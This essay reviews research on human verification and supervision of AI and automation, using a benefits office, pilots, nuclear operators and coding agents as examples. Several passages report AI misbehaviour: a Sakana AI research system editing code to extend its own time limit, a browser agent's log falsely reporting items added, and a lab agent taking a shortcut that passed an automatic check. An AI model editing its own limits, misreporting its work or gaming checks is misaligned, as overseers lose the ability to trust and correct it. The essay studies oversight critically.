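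Participants trusted a more conversational assistant more, while acting on the verification feature made the information seem less credible to them. That was the right response, since the information was false. But every participant had a misleading assistant, so the experiment can't show whether a check would also have made people distrust a correct one. It measured immediate trust and credibility, and did not test whether anyone became better at spotting false claims later. Trattner notes that the experiment also found no difference in participants' sense of agency, so being required to act is probably not the same as feeling in control.

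A voluntary check helps only people who use it. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that cues to verify an AI search result did not make people more likely to verify it, and that highly credible sources made them less likely to. People mainly wanted to verify what they already doubted. Yazan (2026) likewise found that people continued to rely on a chatbot when they could search the web. Whether they checked depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots.

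Required checks solve this problem but take time on every case, including the many that the AI gets right. An officer who must open the contract before approving a letter may also learn to open it without reading it.

### Evidence before the verdict

An *answer-first* interface shows the AI's verdict before the person records a judgment. An *evidence-first* interface shows the evidence, asks for an initial judgment and only then reveals the verdict. With the second, the officer would see the payslips and the employer's note, decide, and then read the software's draft. The software collects the evidence for her, but she still has to weigh it.

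In the health-claim study that Trattner describes, the evidence-first group later had 21% lower odds of judging a new claim correctly than the answer-first group, although the 95% interval (from 38% lower to 0.2% higher) just includes no difference. The order of evidence and verdict may not explain the result, because the groups also differed in how much feedback they received and whether they could revise their judgments. The AI's verdicts were always correct, so the study could not test whether evidence-first interfaces help people catch AI errors.

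Some designs leave out the verdict. Holmberg and colleagues describe "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending any. The person must make the decision herself, which brings her closer to cooperating, but she still depends on the system's selection of evidence. If that selection leaves out the employer's note, she may weigh everything on the screen carefully and still refuse the allowance.

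### Planted errors

An organisation can also plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. If a screener misses one, the software alerts her, giving her feedback she would rarely get after missing a real weapon.

In a second paper, from 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after targets became rare again. They also found that rarity mainly changes how readily people report a target, rather than how well they can tell one from a distraction. The sessions may therefore lead to more false alarms. They should help a reviewer who has stopped looking carefully more than one who cannot recognise the fault.

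In the benefits office, a manager could plant a few drafts that wrongly count back pay as normal salary, to learn how many the officers catch. The office's ordinary records can't show this. But officers would spend time checking fake letters, and the office would have to make sure that no applicant received one. Officers might also learn to recognise the planted drafts by some irrelevant detail. The manager can only plant the kinds of mistake she knows about, so officers who catch most of them might still miss a new kind.

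### Explanations and second opinions

A good explanation lets a person check one step of an argument instead of the whole decision. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning on radiology cases were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the model's standard output without an explanation. A list of possible diagnoses helped less than the reasoning did.

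*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, across recent studies, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This is compatible with the more favourable finding above. An explanation that the software averaged an applicant's income over three months lets an officer see that it used the wrong period, but a correct explanation that his March pay exceeded the limit makes a wrong refusal more convincing.

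A newer approach is to have other AI systems check the output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The rating averaged the assessments of three language models from different families.

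Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the aids as a package, so it can't show which of them helped. Physicians may have looked harder at the poorly rated recommendations, or they may have followed the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. If they followed the light, the package improved the advice without reducing automation bias. The result also depends on the three models detecting the planted errors. They may be less likely to detect errors they would have made themselves, and a green light on such an error could make a physician less careful.

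Yazan's experiment also supports seeking second opinions. Participants who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while those who used a traditional web search were not. Participants chose which sources to consult, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

### Does verifying maintain skill?

Apart from the health-claim study, these experiments tested decisions people made while they could see the AI's advice. They did not measure how verifying AI outputs affects a person's skill over months or years.

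An officer who verifies drafts practises recognising errors in a finished letter, but gets less practice at searching a file that nobody has summarised or making a decision from what she finds. She probably learned to recognise errors by doing that work. For example, she is suspicious of a high March payslip because she once counted back pay as salary when she calculated incomes by hand.

The Trio experiment offers some support for this view, because the programmers without AI did most of the debugging and had their largest advantage on questions about finding errors. But that comparison was unplanned, and the programmers were learning something new. The claim that experts who already recognise errors well would lose that ability after a year of verifying is an inference, because none of the experiments compared experts who spent a year verifying with similar experts who spent it making decisions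 themselves.

Verifying AI outputs may still build skill. A verifier may see several times as many cases as someone who decides each one by hand, and a wider variety of mistakes. In 2007, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested whether students could learn probability from worked examples that contained errors. Students with good prior knowledge became better at unfamiliar problems when they studied wrong solutions alongside correct ones. Students with little prior knowledge did not, but clearly marking the errors helped them.

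The students knew that some of the solutions were wrong, whereas an officer usually sees correct drafts and may never find out if she approves a wrong one. She learns something from the errors she catches, particularly if she then has to decide the application herself. She misses that practice if she sends the application back to the software for a new draft. Better automated checkers would also leave her fewer errors to catch.

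How an officer checks the software's letters probably affects her skills more than her job title does. If she reads the whole file before the letter, she still practises most of her old work, but the office saves little time. If she reads only the letter, she practises little besides reading letters. Reading only the letter could do even more harm to an officer who joined after the office introduced the software. She is like the students with little prior knowledge in Große and Renkl's study, except that nobody has marked the errors for her.

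## Supervising a system that acts by itself

Unlike an officer who verifies refusal letters, an officer who supervises the software does not have to approve each one. The software sends each letter unless somebody stops it, so doing nothing counts as approval, whether the supervisor studied the file, glanced at the screen or was not paying attention.

The officer can't read every file, either. The office lets the software act alone so that staff spend less time on each file, and if she read them all before the letters went out, she would be doing a verifier's work. Much of her skill lies in choosing which files to open. She has until the evening post to cancel a wrong refusal, and after that she can only send a correction.

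### Situation awareness

A supervisor needs to know what is going on in the system she watches, which psychologists call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who developed the standard account of it, divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The officer perceives that refusals have doubled since Monday. She understands the increase if she connects it with back pay at one large employer, and she projects what will happen next if she realises that the rest of its workers will probably apply by Friday. If she only noticed the increase, she could report it accurately and still leave the software running.

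In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris tested why people struggle to take over from automation. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. At different levels of automation, they decided for themselves, shared the decision with the system, or only watched it decide. When the system failed, those who had only watched took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the manual group but understood less of what the facts meant. Participants who had kept some control over the decisions lost less of this understanding.

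Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a system choose a route can take in the facts about each road without comparing the roads or working out why one is better, as they would have to if they were choosing.

The experiment was too short for anyone to forget how to choose a route, so deskilling does not explain the slower decisions. A supervisor who has only lost track of what the system is doing can catch up by reading the last hour's files.

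Some automation can increase people's awareness of the system they supervise. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people run a simulated control task at several levels of automation. People had higher situation awareness and lower workload when the computer chose among the options. But they recovered less well after the computer failed if it had been carrying out the actions.

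### What AI agents add

The benefits software makes one kind of decision, whereas an AI agent turns a goal into a plan, carries it out with other software, and changes the plan along the way. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, points out that the agent's user therefore hands over the choice of method as well as the work. In one of the report's examples, experiments run by an automated research system from the company Sakana AI exceeded a time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who looked only at the results could have missed this.

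Agents also produce more text than people want to read. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. A person with a list of the birthplaces and a map could answer the question in a few minutes.

Reading an agent's log may not help if the log is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant wanted the agent to add a pizza to an online basket. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In another task, participants and the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual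 aquarium passes, and they got it wrong in ten of twelve completed attempts.

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. The user verifies the actions she is asked about and only supervises the rest. If the requests come too often, she may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue, or turn them off. Anthropic introduced one mode of its coding agent as "a safer way to skip permissions". A user who turns off the requests changes her role from verifying to supervising, perhaps without thinking of it as a change.

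Approval fatigue is plausible but poorly measured. Mitchell and colleagues support the idea with a company's engineering post, an anonymous website on coding patterns, a paper on ways to trap agents, and an experiment on boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles. Some inattention may also be sensible. If 199 of 200 requests are to open harmless files, a user who studies each one is wasting her attention. But a request to delete a database appears in the same approval box, so an inattentive user may approve that too.

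### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their article is a position paper, so the argument depends on the studies it cites, which support some of its steps much better than others.

They begin with the abilities that oversight needs: sustained attention, situation awareness, critical judgment and knowledge of the field. This is the least controversial step, and experiments by Endsley and her colleagues support the part about situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues add that somebody must judge an agent's actions as they happen, because no test can cover every sequence of actions and checking the final output misses some errors. Their argument is right for a payment or a deleted file, but less convincing for code that stays in a separate copy until a developer merges it, since she can still throw the copy away.

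Next, they argue that agents strain these abilities too much. A user has to pursue her own goal while watching for mistakes, following a changing plan and answering requests. The logs are good evidence that the volume is too large, regardless of how strong the evidence on approval fatigue is.

The evidence that strain leads to a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, whose doctors were cooperating with the software and may not have lost any skill. They also cite an experiment that recorded less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is unlike watching an agent, and lower connectivity during a task does not show that someone can no longer do it. The rest of their evidence includes personal accounts, such as a developer's blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and a doctor's essay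 on why he gave up AI note-taking. These accounts are reasonable evidence that the work is dull and that people notice their attention slipping, but dullness, unlike a lost skill, may go away after a holiday.

To conclude that *overseeing* causes the loss, they would need evidence that people who watch agents for months become worse at judging the work than similar people who do it themselves, but they cite no such comparison. The laboratory evidence from Endsley and Kiris shows a temporary lack of awareness, not a lasting loss of skill.

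Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval, so if tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and plans that hide difficulties. Each link is plausible, and they cite research in which users preferred agreeable systems, but they present the whole loop as a potential risk and do not show it operating in any product.

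They consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. This is a good answer. They also appeal to self-reports and brain recordings, but that doesn't answer the objection well because neither shows whether people adapt.

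Their practical recommendation does not depend on the weak steps in the argument. Even a supervisor whose skills never fade can't keep up with an agent that writes faster than she can read, so she needs help managing her attention and the volume of output.

### How developers watch their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all used coding agents several times a week. The developers set limits on an agent in advance, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Only watching it run is supervision in the sense used here, and they rarely did it. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative.

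Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't watch the agent because they broke their work into small tasks. The agent finished each one quickly, and the developer could inspect the result. Not watching would be riskier with longer tasks. Developers reacted to crude signs of trouble, such as a task that took unusually long, rather than following the logs. One had noticed that after half an hour or an hour, an agent started doing things nobody had asked for.

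Developers who caught a problem could not always fix it. One found that an agent kept going wrong even when given the right information, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers can do that because they lose little when an attempt fails, but a benefits office can't start again once applicants have opened its letters.

The developers also felt distant from code they had not written. One spent "quite a bit of time" understanding an agent's code in order to change something as small as a font size. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had known for about a month. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were not qualified to judge Go code. Some developers were reassured when two different agents agreed, although two agents may make the same mistake.

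One developer was more careful, reading and approving every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Developers sensibly checked work more closely when a mistake would do more harm. The study relied on what developers remembered in interviews, so it can't show how many faults they missed.

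### Tutors and a chatbot

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a study of people who supervised an AI system for three months as part of their ordinary job. A university gave 159 statistics students a chatbot to help with exercises. Eight tutors each had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the chatbot had behaved. By then the students had their answers, so a tutor could only influence later conversations. The students had 2,493 interactions with the chatbot over the term, far more than the tutors could have followed live.

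The tutors found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They mainly objected that they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. The comments had no effect for most of the term, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The researchers used them to change the chatbot's instructions once, in week nine. Tutors were also unsure what counted as a fault. One realised they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

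In the same week, the researchers added new features to the tutors' interface. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing odd cases with each other. Being able to message students directly helped some tutors act on a particular mistake. But tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, and no interface could give them a standard for what the chatbot should do. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to set that standard, or each tutor will make up their own.

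The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and eight people are too few for a statistical test. The study also did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes they found. Its evidence is about motivation, which matters because a supervisor who thinks her work is pointless has little reason to keep checking the system's work.

### The right answer by the wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the final figures passed the laboratory's automatic check. The team discovered the shortcut only when it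 examined how the agent had produced the figures.

The lead researcher also showed a quick check for a different task involving leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, and he doesn't have to read the log. But the graph can still look right when every label is off by one frame, which may happen if the agent moves data between two programming languages that number video frames differently.

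A supervisor has to know how flies walk to invent such a check, just as the benefits officer has to know why an honest applicant might have one very high payslip. Passi and Singh argue that to intervene, people need to understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to control it, and that builders tend to supply controls more readily than the understanding needed to use them. Their cases illustrate this well, but they come from a team that was testing agents and examined most of the work afterwards, so they don't show how often supervisors elsewhere miss a bad method. Samir Passi is also an author of the interview study and of Mitchell and colleagues' paper, so the agreement between the three is less independent than it looks.

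### Supports for supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, that agents ask only about consequential actions, leave routine properties to automatic checks, and present related changes together for one review. Grouping should give the reviewer more context and fewer interruptions, but a grouped review comes too late to stop an irreversible action, so a payment or deletion still needs its own request. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and the agent will take any action missing from that list without asking.

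**Summaries that restore context.** Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested such summaries directly. They first had twelve people look for errors in an agent's finished work using three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

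The researchers then built an interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another twelve people. These participants found errors faster than people using the older display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent. With so few participants, the estimates are rough and the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, an interface that saves time but makes people more confident when they miss an error is of doubtful value to a supervisor whose work nobody else checks.

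Having supervisors alternate between watching a system and doing its task by hand has some experimental support. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, people flew a simulator while an automatic system managed the engines. Participants missed most of the system's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, after which they caught significantly more failures than people who had only watched. The experiment tested attention on the same day, so it doesn't show that occasional manual work preserves skill for years. In the benefits office, this kind of rotation would mean giving a supervisor a few applications to decide herself during her shift, not just moving her to another screen.

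Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks. They cite a 2015 experiment by William Helton and Paul Russell, who found that people watching for rare signals benefited more from rest than from switching to another task.

**Limits on the number of systems.** Three agents that need attention at the same moment are harder to supervise than one, but people with too little to do can get distracted. In a 2013 study by Mary Cummings and colleagues, people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, but apparently still did well because they switched back to the task often enough. A sensible limit on agents per person therefore depends on how often and how quickly the systems need help, rather than being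 fixed. Mitchell and colleagues instead suggest sharing long or high-stakes tasks among several people in shifts, so that each can rest.

An organisation could also check its records for signs of supervisor fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the agent's work gets more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge performance. A supervisor who knew about the monitoring could evade it by leaving each file open longer.

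### Which skills supervising exercises

Supervising gives people practice at deciding where to look. The developers learned what their agents usually got wrong and used this to plan the next task. A benefits supervisor sees patterns across hundreds of files that an officer working through one application would miss. One tutor said the task prompted reflection on how they help students, and two others valued learning from the conversations how the chatbot answers. Faas and colleagues warn that this kind of learning could make a tutor's judgment depend on the chatbot, so that the tutor may become less able to assess it independently.

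The supervisor gets little practice at the work itself. She searches a file for the employer's note and weighs it against the payslip only if she opens that file, and a developer who watches an agent doesn't write the code. Both would need these skills to take over. None of the studies of agents tested people without AI before and after a period of supervising, so it is unknown how fast the skills fade in this role.

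Experience may not improve her ability to notice faults either. Unless the warehouse worker complains, she never hears about a wrong refusal in a file she didn't open.

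## Intervening when the system fails

The officer who supervises the benefits software can take over from it only if she notices that something is wrong, works out what it is, and acts on it. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. When forty workers with back pay apply in the same week, she may not notice the extra refusals. She may notice them but attribute them to a general rise in wages. Or she may realise that the software has counted back pay as salary and stop the letters, but find that nobody in the office can still decide forty applications by hand.

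She can also act before she knows what is wrong. If the refusals look odd, she can hold the letters until somebody has read a few files, and the applicants wait a day or two longer. Stopping a system takes much less skill than doing its work, so an organisation that can tolerate a pause needs less skill from the people who intervene. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air and has to find the fault while still flying, which makes aviation a hard test of people's ability to take over.

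### Which flying skills survive automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded the pilots' errors.

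Only two of the pilots ever practised flying without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls, but the pilots as a group still flew fairly well without them. During the arrival they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on 5 of 48, not significantly worse than with the autopilot. They had more trouble holding their speed after breaking off a landing, when a lot happens quickly.

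Navigation was much worse. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But they then lost track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

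The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and made some instruments fail. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots completed each part of the takeover.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
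| Pilot's heading indicator was skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. Many failed to diagnose the problem with the heading indicator, although the cockpit had other heading indicators that worked. Nearly all found the cause of the problem with the airspeed readings, but nearly all also came close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. When the control column first shook to warn them, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half set off the warning at most twice, and the other half set it off 4 to 13 times.

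Casner and colleagues don't report how long each diagnosis took, so some pilots may have found the cause too late rather than responded badly to it. The task was also harder than a real flight because the copilot had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions. A real copilot would probably have caught some of these errors.

The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. But its results follow the same pattern as a 1971 experiment in which Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. The pattern also fits Arthur and colleagues' review, which found larger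 losses on cognitive tasks. If the same holds in the benefits office, an officer might still know which buttons to press long after she can no longer work out why a payslip looks wrong.

#### Following along with the computer

The pilots were supposed to keep checking the computer's navigation, and doing so might preserve the skill. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking, to find out whether they were following the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76).

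Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the skill through disuse. Their study doesn't establish this, because it measured wandering thoughts in the same sessions as the errors. Pilots who concentrate well may just make fewer errors in a given session, or pilots who have lost track of a flight may find it harder to keep their minds on it. An officer who predicts the software's decision on a few files each day before seeing it might keep more of her skill than one who only watches the totals. The study makes this worth trying but doesn't show that it would work.

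### Recent practice and precise flying

Pilots' skill at handling the controls can decline without practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual approach to a runway in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the ideal path. Short-haul pilots flew more precisely than long-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school.

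*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a follow-up on the same pilots, describes the test. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in gusty wind and low cloud. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, while the long-haul first officers had made 2.4 and the long-haul captains 3.5. At each rank the long-haul pilots had more total flying hours, with the captains averaging nearly 15,000, so years of experience apparently did not make up for a lack of recent landings.

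The airline did not assign pilots to short or long flights at random, and the two groups flew different aircraft, an Airbus A320 and the larger A340. Haslbeck and colleagues note that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but acknowledge that the aircraft could explain some of the difference. The pilots' ages also differed, although age had only a minor effect on precision.

Casner and colleagues found that control skills survive, but they recorded only large errors, such as being 300 feet too high, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every deviation from the path. A pilot's flying can become noticeably less precise before she makes a large error, so the two results may not conflict. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, also found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

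### More automation and harder takeovers

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it takes over more stages of a task or more of the work within a stage. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1).

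More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

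The fall was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that made this change, the correlation with routine performance was 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured what happened when people had to take over. Still, it makes sense that people who have been choosing the actions find it easier to continue after a failure. For example, if software only marks the unusual month on a payslip, the officer still makes the award, so she has less to resume when the software fails than if it had been sending the letters.

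The analysis considered only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. Most participants were students in laboratory experiments, so the lumberjack effect, like Endsley and Kiris's result, mainly concerns people who have lost track of what is happening in the task. People who have also gone a long time without using the skill could perform even worse when they take over.

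#### A test with nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear operators working in a full control-room simulator with different degrees of automation. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning advise caution about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

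Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment tested the wrong failure. The automation helped the operators carry out procedures, and it kept working in the failure scenario, in which a valve in the plant failed to close. An aid that still works may well help people deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of how they would manage if the aid broke. Wickens and colleagues add that with only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The operators also reported more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts when they had more automation.

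The reply comes from the researchers who proposed the effect, but their main objection is sound. The benefits office could face either kind of failure. If a large employer changes its payslips, the software will probably help the officers deal with the change as long as it still reads the payslips correctly. If it misreads them, the officers have to manage without it. The results of the nuclear experiment are encouraging for the first situation but don't show what would happen in the second.

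### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

An organisation can prepare for such a failure by keeping a skill reserve, the ability to work unaided when the AI is unavailable. Gan and Gan model mathematically how large a reserve an organisation would choose to keep. In the model, staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Practice and training maintain their skill but cost money, partly because work done by hand is slower. The organisation chooses the reserve that minimises the sum of these costs and the expected harm from missed errors.

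Three sources of evidence help the staff find an error. Anyone can see some of it without special training, the checker supplies some, and trained skill supplies the rest. In the numbers Gan and Gan chose for illustration, the evidence adds up to

E = 0.25 + K + C

where 0.25 is what an untrained person sees, K is skill and C is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when it fails. If the staff wrongly flag 5% of correct work, the share of errors they detect is

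detection = Φ(√E − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. More evidence always improves detection, but once detection is high there are few errors left to find.

If staff have a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection from 53% to 64% with a weak checker (C = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a very good one (C = 16). On a day without the checker, the same unit would raise detection from 21% to 37%. An organisation that weighs days with and without the checker by how often they occur will therefore buy less skill when it has the better checker.

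The next table shows what organisations with three different checkers choose, and what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Skill | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
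| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model in which Gan and Gan chose the rate of skill loss, the costs and the frequency of failures to illustrate the mechanism, rather than measuring them in an organisation.

The organisation with the best checker chooses to keep no routine practice, even though it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from its errors. In the long run it misses fewer errors overall than the organisation with the weakest checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but it misses more while the checker is out of action (41.3% compared with 23.0%). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm those errors do. The calculation assumes that errors are equally frequent and equally harmful at all times. A faulty software update might both disable the checker and introduce errors, and the reserve would then be too small.

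An organisation could instead set a minimum, such as detecting half of all errors even when the checker is down. In the model, this minimum raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and does not raise them for the two with weaker checkers. An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to meet such a minimum voluntarily. If it has the intermediate checker and bears 30% of the harm, it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

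The main result depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. If a better checker produced findings that only an expert could interpret, it could make expertise more valuable, and the organisation might keep more of it. In the model this can also happen under very strict limits on false alarms, when staff and checker together find fewer than half of the errors. The model leaves out automation bias, so its staff always make full use of the evidence they have. An organisation that does not consider future failures may keep less skill than the model predicts, or more if it leaves its old training programme in place.

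### Retraining takes time

In the illustration, the organisation with the best checker recovers most of its detection within ten periods because practice and training take effect from the next period. Real training can take longer, and Gan and Gan use a separate example to work out what that delay requires.

Suppose the staff need a skill of 1 to do the checking by hand, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. They have to cover the period of the failure and the next three. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, and are below the requirement in every period but the first. To have 1 left after three losses, they must start with

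1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

or about 37% more than they need on the first day. In general, if a share q of the skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to count, the starting stock must be the required skill divided by q to the power L − 1. A longer delay raises it quickly. With seven periods before training counts, the staff would need 1/0.9⁶, or about 1.88.

A period can be any length. If it is a month, a 10% loss happens to match the rate that *Procedural skill retention and decay* estimated for accuracy in physical procedures, but the organisation would have to measure its own rate. The extra 37% is an amount of skill, not a number of people, so hiring 37% more officers who can't recognise back pay would not help.

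The stock can be smaller if some training is already under way when the checker fails, if the failure ends sooner, or if qualified help arrives. Working by hand during the failure may also restore the skill. The benefits officers would get plenty of practice in the first week, but that week's applicants would get decisions from people still relearning the job.

### Accepting more false alarms

Staff can also detect more errors, without any extra skill, if they become quicker to suspect them. In Gan and Gan's illustration, when the checker fails, the organisation with the best checker detects 21.5% of errors if it wrongly flags at most 5% of correct work, and 50.6% if it wrongly flags up to 20%.

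For every 1,000 correct letters, the benefits officers would then hold back 200 instead of 50. Someone would have to review the extra 150 without the tool that saved the office time. Applicants would wait longer, but a late letter is usually easier to put right than a wrong refusal. At the extreme, the officers could hold back every letter until the checker works again, which requires no skill in finding errors.

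If the work has to continue without the checker, detecting 90% of errors requires a skill of 8.31 when staff may wrongly flag 5% of correct work, and 4.26 when they may wrongly flag 20%. The organisation with the best checker has a skill of only 0.48, so it would fall far short even if its staff became more suspicious and accepted the higher rate of false flags.

### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

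Some regulators already require people to practise. The US federal regulation *Pilot qualification* (eCFR) requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the 90 days before they serve on a flight. They may do all of them in an approved simulator.

A pilot who has not stayed current must make three take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach in the poorest conditions the airline is authorised to land in. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and can require further exercises. Under this rule, a lapsed pilot therefore has to do more than one who has stayed current, though airline pilots also have separate training and tests.

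eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* requires an operator at a US power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. An operator who misses this minimum must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete plant tour and shift handover procedures, before resuming the job. The tour and handovers help the operator catch up on the state of the plant.

The requalification rules, also in eCFR, add an annual operating test. Every year, operators must also practise responding to a loss of coolant, a loss of electrical power and several other emergencies. Every two years, they must practise responding to rarer faults, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction.

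| | US airline pilots | US power reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
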